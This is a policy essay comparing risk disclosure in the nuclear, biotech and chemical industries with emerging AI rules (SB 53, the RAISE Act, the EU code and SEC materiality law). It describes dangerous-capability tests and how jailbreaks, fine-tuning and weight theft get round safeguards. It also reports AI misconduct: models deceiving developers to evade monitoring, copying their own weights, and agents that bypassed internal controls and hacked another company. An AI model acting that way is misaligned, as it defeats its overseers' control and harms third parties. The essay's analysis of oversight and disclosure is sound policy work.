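# How nuclear, biotech and chemical companies disclose catastrophic risk, and what carries over to AI

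## Tests for dangerous AI capabilities and who must be told the results

Nuclear utilities, biotech firms and chemical producers all have a small chance of causing great harm, and they learn about that risk before outsiders do. US law gives each its own duties to share what it learns. A nuclear plant operator must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of certain events within hours. A chemical company that obtains information suggesting a substantial risk from one of its substances must report it to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), even if nobody has fallen ill. A listed biotech company whose drug trial fails must judge whether its investors need to know.

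The developers of the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are now in a similar position to nuclear, biotech and chemical companies. They test their models before release, and some tests show that a model could help somebody make a weapon or break into computer systems, or that the model itself behaves dangerously. The rules on who must be told about such results are new and patchy. People who want better rules often look to the older industries for examples, but they disagree about which industry to copy.

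### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to large-scale harm. For biological weapons, the cheapest test is a multiple-choice exam on topics such as how pathogens spread or how laboratories grow them. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that it would help a person with bad intentions more than a textbook and a search engine would.

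In an uplift study, researchers measure how much a model helps people without laboratory training. They split participants at random into two groups and give both the same task, such as planning a harmless procedure that resembles a step in making a pathogen. Both groups may use the internet, but only one may use the model. The uplift is the difference between their success rates. Suppose 10 novices in 100 succeed without the model and 25 in 100 succeed with it. The uplift is then 15 percentage points. These studies are slow and expensive, and when the groups are small, the difference may be partly due to chance.

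Either result depends on which version of the model the testers used. Before release, developers add safeguards by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and by filtering its inputs and outputs. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) define the version before safeguards as one that refuses nothing. Developers sometimes have to build that version specially, because refusal training is mixed in with the rest of the training.

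Testing the model without safeguards is useful, even though no customer will use that version, because attackers can get access to it or to something close to it. They can find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They can train the refusals away, using a service that lets customers train a model further on their own data. Or they can steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Results from before safeguards are added estimate what an attacker could do after succeeding at any of these, though testers may miss some of what the model can do. Results from after safeguards are added show what the released product will do for someone who asks, but they set only a lower bound on the harm, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.

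Bowen and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, want developers to report both how much dangerous knowledge a model has and how reliably it refuses dangerous requests, because the refusal score alone does not show whether the weights are safe to release. If a model refuses every dangerous request and also lacks dangerous knowledge, the developer can probably let anyone download it. If it refuses just as reliably but has the knowledge, safety depends entirely on the safeguards. The developer might still offer such a model through a monitored service, but should not release the weights and has to guard them against theft. A model that knows little but refuses badly may also be safe to release, but its more capable successor will not be unless the safeguards improve.

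Developers publish their results in a model report, also called a system card, which is released with a new model and describes its intended uses, tests and safeguards. These reports have varied widely in how much they disclose. When Bowen and colleagues surveyed the companies in early 2025, OpenAI's report on its o1 model gave scores before and after safeguards. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude models for weapons knowledge but gave no results after safeguards. Meta gave its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 one public sentence, reporting that it had found no meaningful uplift, and the report on DeepSeek-V3 contained no safety evaluation. Those models are long out of date, but because the survey predates every rule described below, it shows what companies published when the choice was entirely theirs. Researchers have since proposed a reporting standard, STREAM, for this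 part of a model report.

### Events, findings and general risks

A company can disclose three kinds of information about a danger. It can report an event, such as a model breaking into another firm's servers. It can report a finding, such as the result of the uplift study above, when it has learned something but nothing has happened. Or it can warn of a general risk, as companies do in the risk factors of a prospectus like the one Anthropic filed in October 2026.

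Disclosure rules are easiest to write for events, because an event has a date and usually a victim. Test findings vary in severity, so somebody has to judge when a result is bad enough to report. A general warning is easy to write, but it may stay true for years without showing whether the danger has grown since the last one.

Who receives the test results matters as much as what they contain. A regulator can keep the results confidential, ask follow-up questions and order changes. Investors have a claim to material information, which in US securities law means information a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Members of the public bear the risk whether or not they own shares, but anything a company tells them also reaches people who want to misuse the model.

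Companies therefore end up describing the same facts several times, and their accounts can become inconsistent. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) warns lawyers about this with a case from self-driving cars. In October 2023 a vehicle belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. It was required to tell federal and state regulators what had actually happened, but the full account reached the public only after California's motor vehicle department suspended its permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court let key claims go ahead, comparing what Cruise had told everyone else with the regulatory record. A confidential report to a regulator can thus become evidence in a shareholders' suit, which gives an AI developer's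 lawyers a reason to care about its wording.

### The rules for AI developers

Three sets of rules matter most at present. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, generally known as SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The state was still working out how to implement it in November 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amended version, much closer to California's law, on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The act is not yet in force, and the section that contains its reporting duties, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422*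 (2026), has an effective date of January 1, 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how to meet them.

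| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from having good reason to believe an incident has occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
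| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, the police or another suitable authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, the police or another suitable authority | The Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027; the reports are exempt from public-records requests | Anonymised yearly totals from 2028; the reports are exempt from public-records requests | No duty to publish incident reports |
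| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The two American laws share most of their definitions. They cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Their central term is "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share value does not count as damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime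 without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The second and third are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This requires no harm, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to bring it out and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

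That leaves a lot out. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face (Merken and Scarcella 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Reuters). SB 53 did not cover the incident, which the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, now calls a mistake (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A break-in at a company's servers normally injures nobody, so unless the loss exceeds $1 billion, only the entry on deception could apply, and even that is open to argument over what a given test was designed to bring out. New York adopted the same list, so its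 shorter deadline would not have helped.

Both states rely mainly on developers publishing their findings when they release a model. A large developer that deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include all of this in a model report. Neither law requires results from both before and after safeguards are applied, and the summaries need not include scores. The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the nature of the redactions and the reasons for them, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the full text for five years.

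Companies use some models internally for months before release, or never release them. Large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, by default every three months. The California Legislature exempted both these summaries and the incident reports from public-records requests, reasoning that they might contain information that could threaten public safety. Officials may still share incident reports with other parts of government.

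Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so, and injured members of the public cannot sue under either act. Davis Polk notes that New York's act lacks California's protection for employees who report dangers, though it does let a state regulator write further rules.

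### Fuller reports in Europe

The European code requires developers to disclose much more about their findings. By the time a developer puts a model on the market, it must give the regulator, the AI Office, a long document that the code also calls a Model Report. The developer may redact it only on the basis of national security law. In the report, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also provide all evaluation results that bear on the risks, an account of how it ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The developer also includes reports from outside evaluators, where confidentiality permits, and an outline of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

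The file must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks at full capability. Bowen and colleagues found a similar comparison in the second draft of the code and feared that later drafts might drop it. The final text keeps it, so a European official can see both results, while a reader in California may not get both.

The duty continues after release. If the developer has reason to think that its justification no longer holds, for example after a near miss or because better test methods cast doubt on the old results, it must update the file and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. It generally does this every six months anyway for its most capable models. The public gets less, since developers publish only a summarised version, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. They may cut anything that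 would weaken safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

The code has lower thresholds for reporting incidents than the American laws. A serious cyberattack counts even if nobody is hurt, and so does a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to start the reporting period. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. Further reports follow at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final one, with a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days after that. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, presumably so that companies are less afraid to file one.

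The code may bind developers less firmly than its detail suggests. It is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained when the code was published. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Signing does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act, and developers that don't sign must still meet the act's requirements some other way. The European Commission has had the power to fine developers only since August 2, 2026, when it also gained the right to demand documents and examine models directly, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also order a model off the market. However, the Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with developers and will use its stronger powers where those are not enough.

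### What nobody has to announce

Suppose the uplift study from the start of this section produces a bad result six months after the model went on sale. In Europe, the developer would probably have to update its file for the AI Office. In California and New York, it would not have to publish anything new until it released another model or substantially changed this one, because a test result is not an incident. If the developer had not yet released the model, the result might appear in a confidential quarterly summary, but only if the developer was using the model internally and had assessed the catastrophic risk of doing so.

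Federal law and state breach-notification laws do little to fill this gap. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its product is. Merken and Scarcella concluded in September 2026 that a company which discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to tell the public if there is no breach, misled customer or investor concern. A bill in Congress would require developers to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

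There are four competing views on what AI developers should have to disclose. One is that securities law already has the right test, and that developers should disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor, as biotech firms do with their trials. Another is that AI rules should follow those for nuclear plants and list the events to be reported, each with a deadline in hours or days, so that as little as possible depends on the company's judgement. Others prefer the chemical industry's rule, under which the duty starts earlier, when a company obtains information that points to a substantial risk, even if nothing has gone wrong. Others would give the authorities full results and everyone else a summary, because the details might help an attacker. Critics of all four views reply that AI is too unlike these industries for their rules to fit.

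## The case for letting importance to investors decide

Companies listed in the United States must already disclose many kinds of bad news if it would matter to investors. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this system for AI, modelled on the way securities law treats cyberattacks. Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly, who run the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, argue that regulators should look at how an AI system affects a company's business rather than at what it could do in the abstract. Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), favours the same test but thinks the existing rules already apply it.

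Under a materiality rule, which requires companies to disclose what is important to investors, nobody has to list the dangers in advance. California's legislature did write such a list, and it did not cover the Hugging Face hack of July 2026. A materiality rule can also cover test results as easily as accidents, since either may change what a company is worth. More people can enforce it too, because shareholders can sue a company that misleads them, whereas injured members of the public cannot sue under California's or New York's AI law.

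### What companies have to file

Listed companies file an annual report on Form 10-K and quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. In between, they file a Form 8-K when certain important events occur. A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Anyone can read these documents.

The Supreme Court set out the reasonable-investor definition of materiality in TSC v. Northway (1976). Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what filings must contain, applies that definition to risks. A company must describe in its prospectus and annual report the material factors that make its shares speculative or risky, and explain how each one affects the company. Item 105 discourages warnings that could apply to any company.

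The share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to figures cited in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). Investors learn little from many of these warnings, because a company's lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. Atkins has complained that risk factors are too long and defensive, and has suggested replacing some of them with a standard set of baseline risks, according to Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026).

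Companies use Form 8-K to report news that cannot wait. Some items apply automatically, for example when a company goes bankrupt. Others require a judgement about materiality, including Item 1.05, which the SEC added for cybersecurity incidents in 2023. After discovering an incident, a company must decide without unreasonable delay whether it is material. If it is, the company has four business days from that decision, rather than from the discovery, to file a description of what happened and how it is likely to affect the business. The company may leave out technical details that would hamper its response, and the US Attorney General can delay the filing if it would endanger national security or public safety.

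A ransomware attack that would cripple a small firm may not be material to a large one with plenty of cash, the lawyer Michelle Reed explained in Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* (2026). But companies must consider more than the cost of repairs relative to their revenue. SEC staff also expect them to describe harm to their reputation, competitiveness and customer relationships, even if they cannot yet quantify it, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

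Item 1.05 would cover a material theft of a listed developer's model weights, but not a bad result from an uplift study, because nobody has interfered with the company's computer systems. Investors would have to learn of such a result some other way, probably through the risk factors.

### Small chances and large losses

Dangerous-capability evaluations deal with harm that may never happen, so a disclosure rule for them has to account for uncertainty. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in Basic v. Levinson in 1988. Basic, a manufacturer, had denied being in merger talks while they were under way. Shareholders who sold before the merger, for less than the buyer later paid, sued. The company wanted a fixed rule under which talks become material only once the parties agree in principle on price and structure. The court rejected that rule and said that materiality depends on how probable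 an event is and how large its effect on the company would be.

The court did not give a formula, but a natural way to apply the test is to multiply probability by magnitude. A 10% chance of losing half the company's value is an expected loss of 5%, and so is a 50% chance of losing a tenth of it. A company therefore cannot dismiss a danger merely because it is unlikely. The court also held in Matrixx v. Siracusano (2011), a case about a cold remedy, that a finding can be important to investors without being statistically significant. The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025), a post from Strauss and O'Reilly's project, notes that people who study AI risk weigh probability and magnitude in the same way.

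Someone still has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. A company can use past mergers to judge how often merger talks succeed, but there is no similar record of AI catastrophes. In Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), partner Joe Hall also questions whether the disclosure regime can cope with systems whose behaviour the companies deploying them cannot fully predict.

### Silence and half-truths

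A company must disclose a material fact only if a rule requires it or if the company has said something that is misleading without it. The Supreme Court's unanimous 2024 decision in Macquarie v. Moab made this limit more important. Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored, among other things, a high-sulphur fuel oil. An international shipping rule was about to cut demand for that fuel, but the company did not discuss the rule in its filings. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell by about 41%.

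Moab, an investor, argued that the SEC's rules had required Macquarie to discuss this known trend, and that its silence was therefore fraud. The court disagreed, holding that investors can sue over a half-truth but not over pure silence under Rule 10b-5(b), the main anti-fraud rule. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared pure silence to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

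Despite the ruling, the SEC can still act against a company that leaves required information out of its annual report. A separate statute also lets shareholders sue over a registration statement that omits a material fact the rules required it to include. Staying silent is therefore riskiest for an AI developer when it first sells shares to the public, as Anthropic plans to do.

Once a company warns investors, the warning has to fit what the company already knows. In March 2018, Google found a flaw in its social network Google+ that had exposed users' private data for about three years. An internal memo warned that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators. Google's parent, Alphabet, said in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors described such failures as something that could happen. After The Wall Street Journal revealed the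 flaw, investors sued, and in 2021 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit let part of the case go ahead. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The same court went further in a case against Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned that outsiders could gain improper access to its users' data. Investors said it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. Facebook replied that the misuse had not yet hurt its business. The court held that the warning could still mislead investors because it presented something that had happened as a mere possibility. The Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling but dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding it. The ruling therefore stands in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. Courts elsewhere can be more lenient. The Sixth Circuit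 held in 2015 that investors generally can't sue over a risk factor that said "may" about something already under way.

Suppose a developer warns in its risk factors that its models "could" help people make biological weapons, when its own uplift study has already found that the latest one would. Investors could argue that the warning was a half-truth, as in the Facebook case. The developer would answer that nobody has used the model to make a weapon, so the risk is still hypothetical. The investors would have a better case if the warning had been about what the model can do, because the study would already have established that. A developer might avoid the problem by warning only about misuse.

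### Telling regulators one thing and investors another

The new AI laws will give shareholders much more to compare with a company's filings. Pao and colleagues describe a second part of the Cruise ruling that matters for AI companies. Cruise's executives had called its cars both "fully driverless" and "Level 4". The court dismissed the claims about "fully driverless" because investors would have taken it to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. It let the claims about "Level 4" proceed because that term has a technical definition the court could check the cars against.

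AI developers could easily make the same mistake. A model report might describe safeguards that cover one family of models, while the chief executive tells investors that they cover "all" the company's systems. Pao and colleagues advise companies to check their statements to investors for words like "all" and "every", and to keep terms consistent between audiences.

A Connecticut law creates another kind of record by requiring large AI developers to give their directors and officers quarterly summaries of employees' internal reports of catastrophic risk. The public does not see these summaries, but if a disaster lowered the share price, investors could cite them as evidence that the company's leaders knew its public statements were wrong.

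Securities law can punish inconsistency in documents that other laws require, which is a point in favour of using it. The threat of a lawsuit is also growing, as shareholders filed 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2023. But companies can respond by saying less. Pao and colleagues recommend plain, non-technical language in public statements as the safer course, and point out that courts often treat general claims about safety as puffery. An investor who wants to know how much a model helped novices in a test would learn little from a company that followed this advice.

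### What Strauss and O'Reilly would change

Under the proposal, the SEC would start by publishing guidance on which AI events and risks are likely to be material. *Quality over Quantity* suggests examples similar to what safety testing measures, such as an unusual rise in a model's harmful outputs or in the success rate of jailbreaks. These events would prompt the company to consider whether it needed to make a filing, but would not automatically require one. A change to a model's safeguards could also prompt this review if it was likely to alter the rate of harmful outputs.

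A new item on Form 8-K would then cover AI incidents, much as Item 1.05 covers cyberattacks. The effect on the business would trigger the report, so a company would report a model change only if it had consequences such as mispriced loans, compensation to customers or the shutdown of a service. Annual reports would gain a permanent section on how the company tests and monitors its AI systems, who is responsible for them, and which suppliers it depends on. Machine-readable labels would make it easier to compare companies.

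To show that companies need the guidance, the project collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. Most were about commercial matters such as licensing deals and financial results, and safety rarely came up, though the researchers had not yet analysed the full texts. Many companies filed under Item 8.01, a catch-all item for voluntary disclosures, which suggests that they were unsure where AI news belonged. Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together made well under 1% of the filings.

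None of this would apply to a company that stays private. Strauss and O'Reilly therefore also want to undo parts of the JOBS Act of 2012, which raised the number of shareholders a company can have before it must report publicly, in most cases from 500 to 2,000. In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025), they complain that OpenAI and Anthropic raised huge sums while disclosing less than their listed competitors.

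Strauss and O'Reilly want companies to disclose risks that come from competition for profit and market share, which is far from a plan for catastrophic risk. In the same article, they say that stories about a runaway superintelligence do not belong in corporate filings. They accept that no disclosure regime will fix every AI risk, but expect one based on materiality to reveal urgent hazards.

Some evidence suggests that guidance changes what companies write. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) discusses studies which found that companies reported more about their cybersecurity risks after the SEC issued new guidelines. But the added text was not always informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that the SEC's 2011 cybersecurity guidance led companies to warn of attacks regardless of how exposed they were. After the guidance, a warning was a weaker predictor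 of a later breach than it had been before.

### What the SEC is willing to do

Like the proposal, the current SEC emphasizes materiality, but it does not want new AI rules. In December 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their operations and customers. The committee wanted to fit this reporting into existing disclosure items and give companies up to a year to prepare, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*.

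Atkins rejected the idea at the same meeting. In his *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (Atkins, 2025), he said that companies must already tell investors how AI materially affects their results, risks and business model, and that the SEC should not write new requirements for every "new thing". Commissioner Mark Uyeda warned against using securities law as a back door to regulating AI, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address* (2026). In March 2026 Atkins added that separate disclosure lists for every technology could hide what matters under too much detail. The president may still want one prescriptive rule, since Donald Trump said in November that the SEC was planning to make the term "super intelligence" mandatory, according to *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term* (Bramwell, 2026).

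David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, told Reuters in an interview on October 30, 2026 that the agency is monitoring what AI companies tell their investors (*US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, Prentice, 2026). His main concern was that companies make accurate disclosures about material information, and where they don't, he said, "enforcement will be present". The article presents investors' fears of an AI bubble as the context for his remarks and does not mention dangerous capabilities.

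The SEC's earlier cases fit that focus on money. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). The agency's total enforcement actions fell to 348 in the year to September 2026, although its leaders say they don't measure success by the number of cases, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

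### Harm that shareholders do not bear

The main objection to the investor's test is that a disaster can cost society far more than it costs the company's owners. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its model causes a disaster that wipes the company out. The shareholders' expected loss is $1 billion a year, or 0.1% of the company's value, which is less than its shares might move on an ordinary day. If the same disaster would do $100 trillion of harm to society, the expected harm is $100 billion a year, a hundred times the shareholders' expected loss.

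The two figures differ because shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Once a disaster is bad enough to destroy the company, making it a hundred times worse costs them nothing more as owners. Suppose a new evaluation doubles the estimated chance of such a disaster to 2 in 1,000. Society's expected loss rises by $100 billion a year, but the shareholders' rises by only $1 billion. The company's lawyers might therefore reasonably decide the result is not material.

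Counting only one year understates the shareholders' loss, because the risk returns every year. If profits are steady and investors discount future profits at 5% a year, a 1-in-1,000 risk every year lowers the value of the company by about 2%. That might be material. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that errors below 5% are immaterial, but SEC staff have warned since 1999 against relying on it alone. The calculation still leaves out nearly all the harm to everyone else.

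In *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?* (Ervine, 2026), the securities lawyer Meredith Ervine asks who would be left to sue if AI caused human extinction. Ervine searched companies' filings for warnings of this kind and found some that mentioned AI's broad effects on society, but they described those effects as a danger to the company's reputation.

Supporters of the investor's test can fairly reply that a company usually starts losing money long before any catastrophe. In the same invented example, suppose the evaluation also creates a 20% chance that a regulator will block a new model worth $100 billion to the company. The expected loss is $20 billion, or 2% of the company's value, and most investors would want to know about it. Customers may also leave, and insurers may raise their prices. Companies already face lawsuits over harms much smaller in scale. In May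 2025 a court let a case proceed against Character.AI and Google over the suicide of a teenager whom a chatbot had allegedly encouraged.

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether harm to others does appear in companies' filings. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had supplied or used the AI systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into 24 types of risk, and people who checked samples largely agreed with the sorting. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare the company's filings from before and after. In half of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing.

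Disclosure depended heavily on who was harmed. Companies had covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet's annual reports warned of the first type of risk but not the second.

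The researchers matched incidents to disclosures in a way that was fairly generous to the companies, since a general sentence about the risks of their AI could count as disclosure. When the researchers used seven broad categories instead of 24, companies still missed 42% of the incidents. But a missed incident does not show that the company broke the law, because the risk may not have been material to its investors. Most of the incidents were also unlike the catastrophes that frontier developers test for, which could ruin the company as well as harm the public.

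The study concludes that public authorities could make more of these harms material by holding companies accountable for them. The investor's test therefore works best when other laws make harm expensive. For the $1 trillion developer, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is a millionth of the company's value. The European Union's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be much harder for investors to ignore.

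## How biotech firms disclose clinical holds and failed trials

Several drug companies have kept quiet about safety problems or regulators' doubts that later cut the price of their securities by a fifth or more, and the courts have not always held this against them. This happened in an industry where the investor's test should be especially likely to work. Safety findings can be very expensive for a biotech company's shareholders, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a drug trial or refuse to approve the drug, and many small companies have only one drug that matters.

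### From trial application to clinical hold

A company can test a new drug in the laboratory and on animals without the FDA's permission. Before giving it to people, the company must file an investigational new drug application. The application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency objects, as Advarra's *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities* explains. An ethics board must also approve the trial.

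Once the trial is under way, the company must send the FDA urgent safety reports. The eCFR's *IND safety reporting* sets two deadlines. The company usually has 15 calendar days from when it determines that it has something to report. If a patient unexpectedly dies or nearly dies and the drug may be the cause, the company has only 7 days from when it first receives the information, so it can't gain time by deliberating. The 15-day reports also go to every doctor testing the drug, since their own patients may be in danger.

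Patients in trials are often seriously ill, and some would get worse or die even if they never took the drug. The company therefore has to report a medical problem only if it is serious, the company has not already warned the trial's doctors about it, and some evidence suggests that the drug caused it. A single case is enough evidence when the problem is rare and drugs are a well-known cause, as with some liver injuries. For common problems, the company has to compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not. Ten heart attacks among 1,000 patients taking the drug might mean little alone, but they would be worrying if a similar group of 1,000 not taking it had only two.

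The company must also report findings when nobody has been hurt. If an animal study suggests a significant risk to people, for example by showing that the drug causes cancer in rats, the 15-day deadline applies even if somebody else did the study. Filing a report is not an admission of fault, as is also the case under the European code for AI.

The FDA can impose a clinical hold if it thinks a trial is too dangerous. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines a hold as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already running. The agency first tries to settle the problem with the company, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, according to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures Clinical Hold*. It can impose the hold by telephone but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days.

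### Who tells investors

The FDA generally leaves it to companies to announce clinical holds and failed trials. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* (2014) bars the agency from even revealing that a trial application exists, unless its existence is already public. Other confidentiality rules cover the data in the application. In 2001 the FDA proposed making some information about gene therapy trials public, but it withdrew the proposal 15 years later, according to FDAnews' *FDA Withdraws Rule Proposing Public Disclosure of IND Data from Gene Therapies* (2016).

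Form 8-K has no item for clinical holds. A company that wants to announce one usually issues a press release and files it under the catch-all Item 8.01 or under Item 7.01, which covers information that a company is giving to investors anyway. Stock exchanges also tell listed companies to publish material news promptly, but shareholders generally can't sue to enforce those rules. In practice, the company's lawyers have to decide whether the hold is material and whether staying silent would make its other statements misleading.

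Two announcements by Biopure, a small Massachusetts firm that was developing a blood substitute called Hemopure, show how much the wording matters. On May 22, 2003, the company filed a Form 8-K containing its quarterly results, which said under "Recent Corporate Events" that it was "preparing for a Phase 2a in-hospital trauma trial". Six weeks earlier, the FDA had barred it from starting that trial. Biopure (2005) was much clearer about a later trauma trial that the US Navy wanted to run, saying the application was "currently on hold at the FDA", mainly because of the agency's concerns about the balance of risks and benefits. By then the SEC had sued the company over the first hold.

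### Biopure's hidden hold

Biopure's survival depended on Hemopure, a product made from cow's blood. The company had never made a profit and had to keep selling new shares to stay in business. In July 2002 it asked the FDA to approve Hemopure for patients having orthopaedic surgery. In March 2003 it applied to test the product on trauma victims as well.

According to the SEC's 2005 complaint, FDA staff imposed the hold by telephone on April 9, 2003, and chief executive Thomas Moore knew about it by the next day. A week later, Biopure filed documents to sell up to a million shares. The documents mentioned its plans for trauma patients but not the hold. On April 25, the FDA explained in writing that patients who received Hemopure in the surgery trial had suffered more life-threatening problems, including deaths and cardiac arrests, than patients who received human blood.

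Biopure asked the FDA to lift the hold. The agency refused and demanded at least three more studies in pigs. It also extended its review of the surgery application by 90 days, because Biopure's arguments against the hold contained new analyses of the surgery data. Moore told investors that the extension was "a very positive development".

On July 30 the FDA sent Biopure a complete response letter, the agency's name for a letter declining to approve a drug in its current form. Biopure's press release two days later gave the impression of good news, and the shares closed up 22%. In September, a prospectus correctly called the letter a complete response letter. When the share price fell, Biopure told investors that a junior lawyer at an outside firm had made a mistake, and it removed the phrase.

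Biopure did not disclose the trauma hold until December 24, more than eight months after the telephone call. It had raised over $35 million from investors in the meantime, and its shares had fallen almost 66% from their August 1 price as the facts became public, according to the SEC (2006).

BioCentury's *Biopure hematology news* reported that Biopure denied it had needed to disclose a hold on a proposed trial for a new use while its main application was still under review. But the FDA had based the hold on data from the main application. Biopure had also kept telling investors about its plans for trauma patients, so its silence about the hold made those statements misleading and made the company easier to sue than if it had never mentioned those plans.

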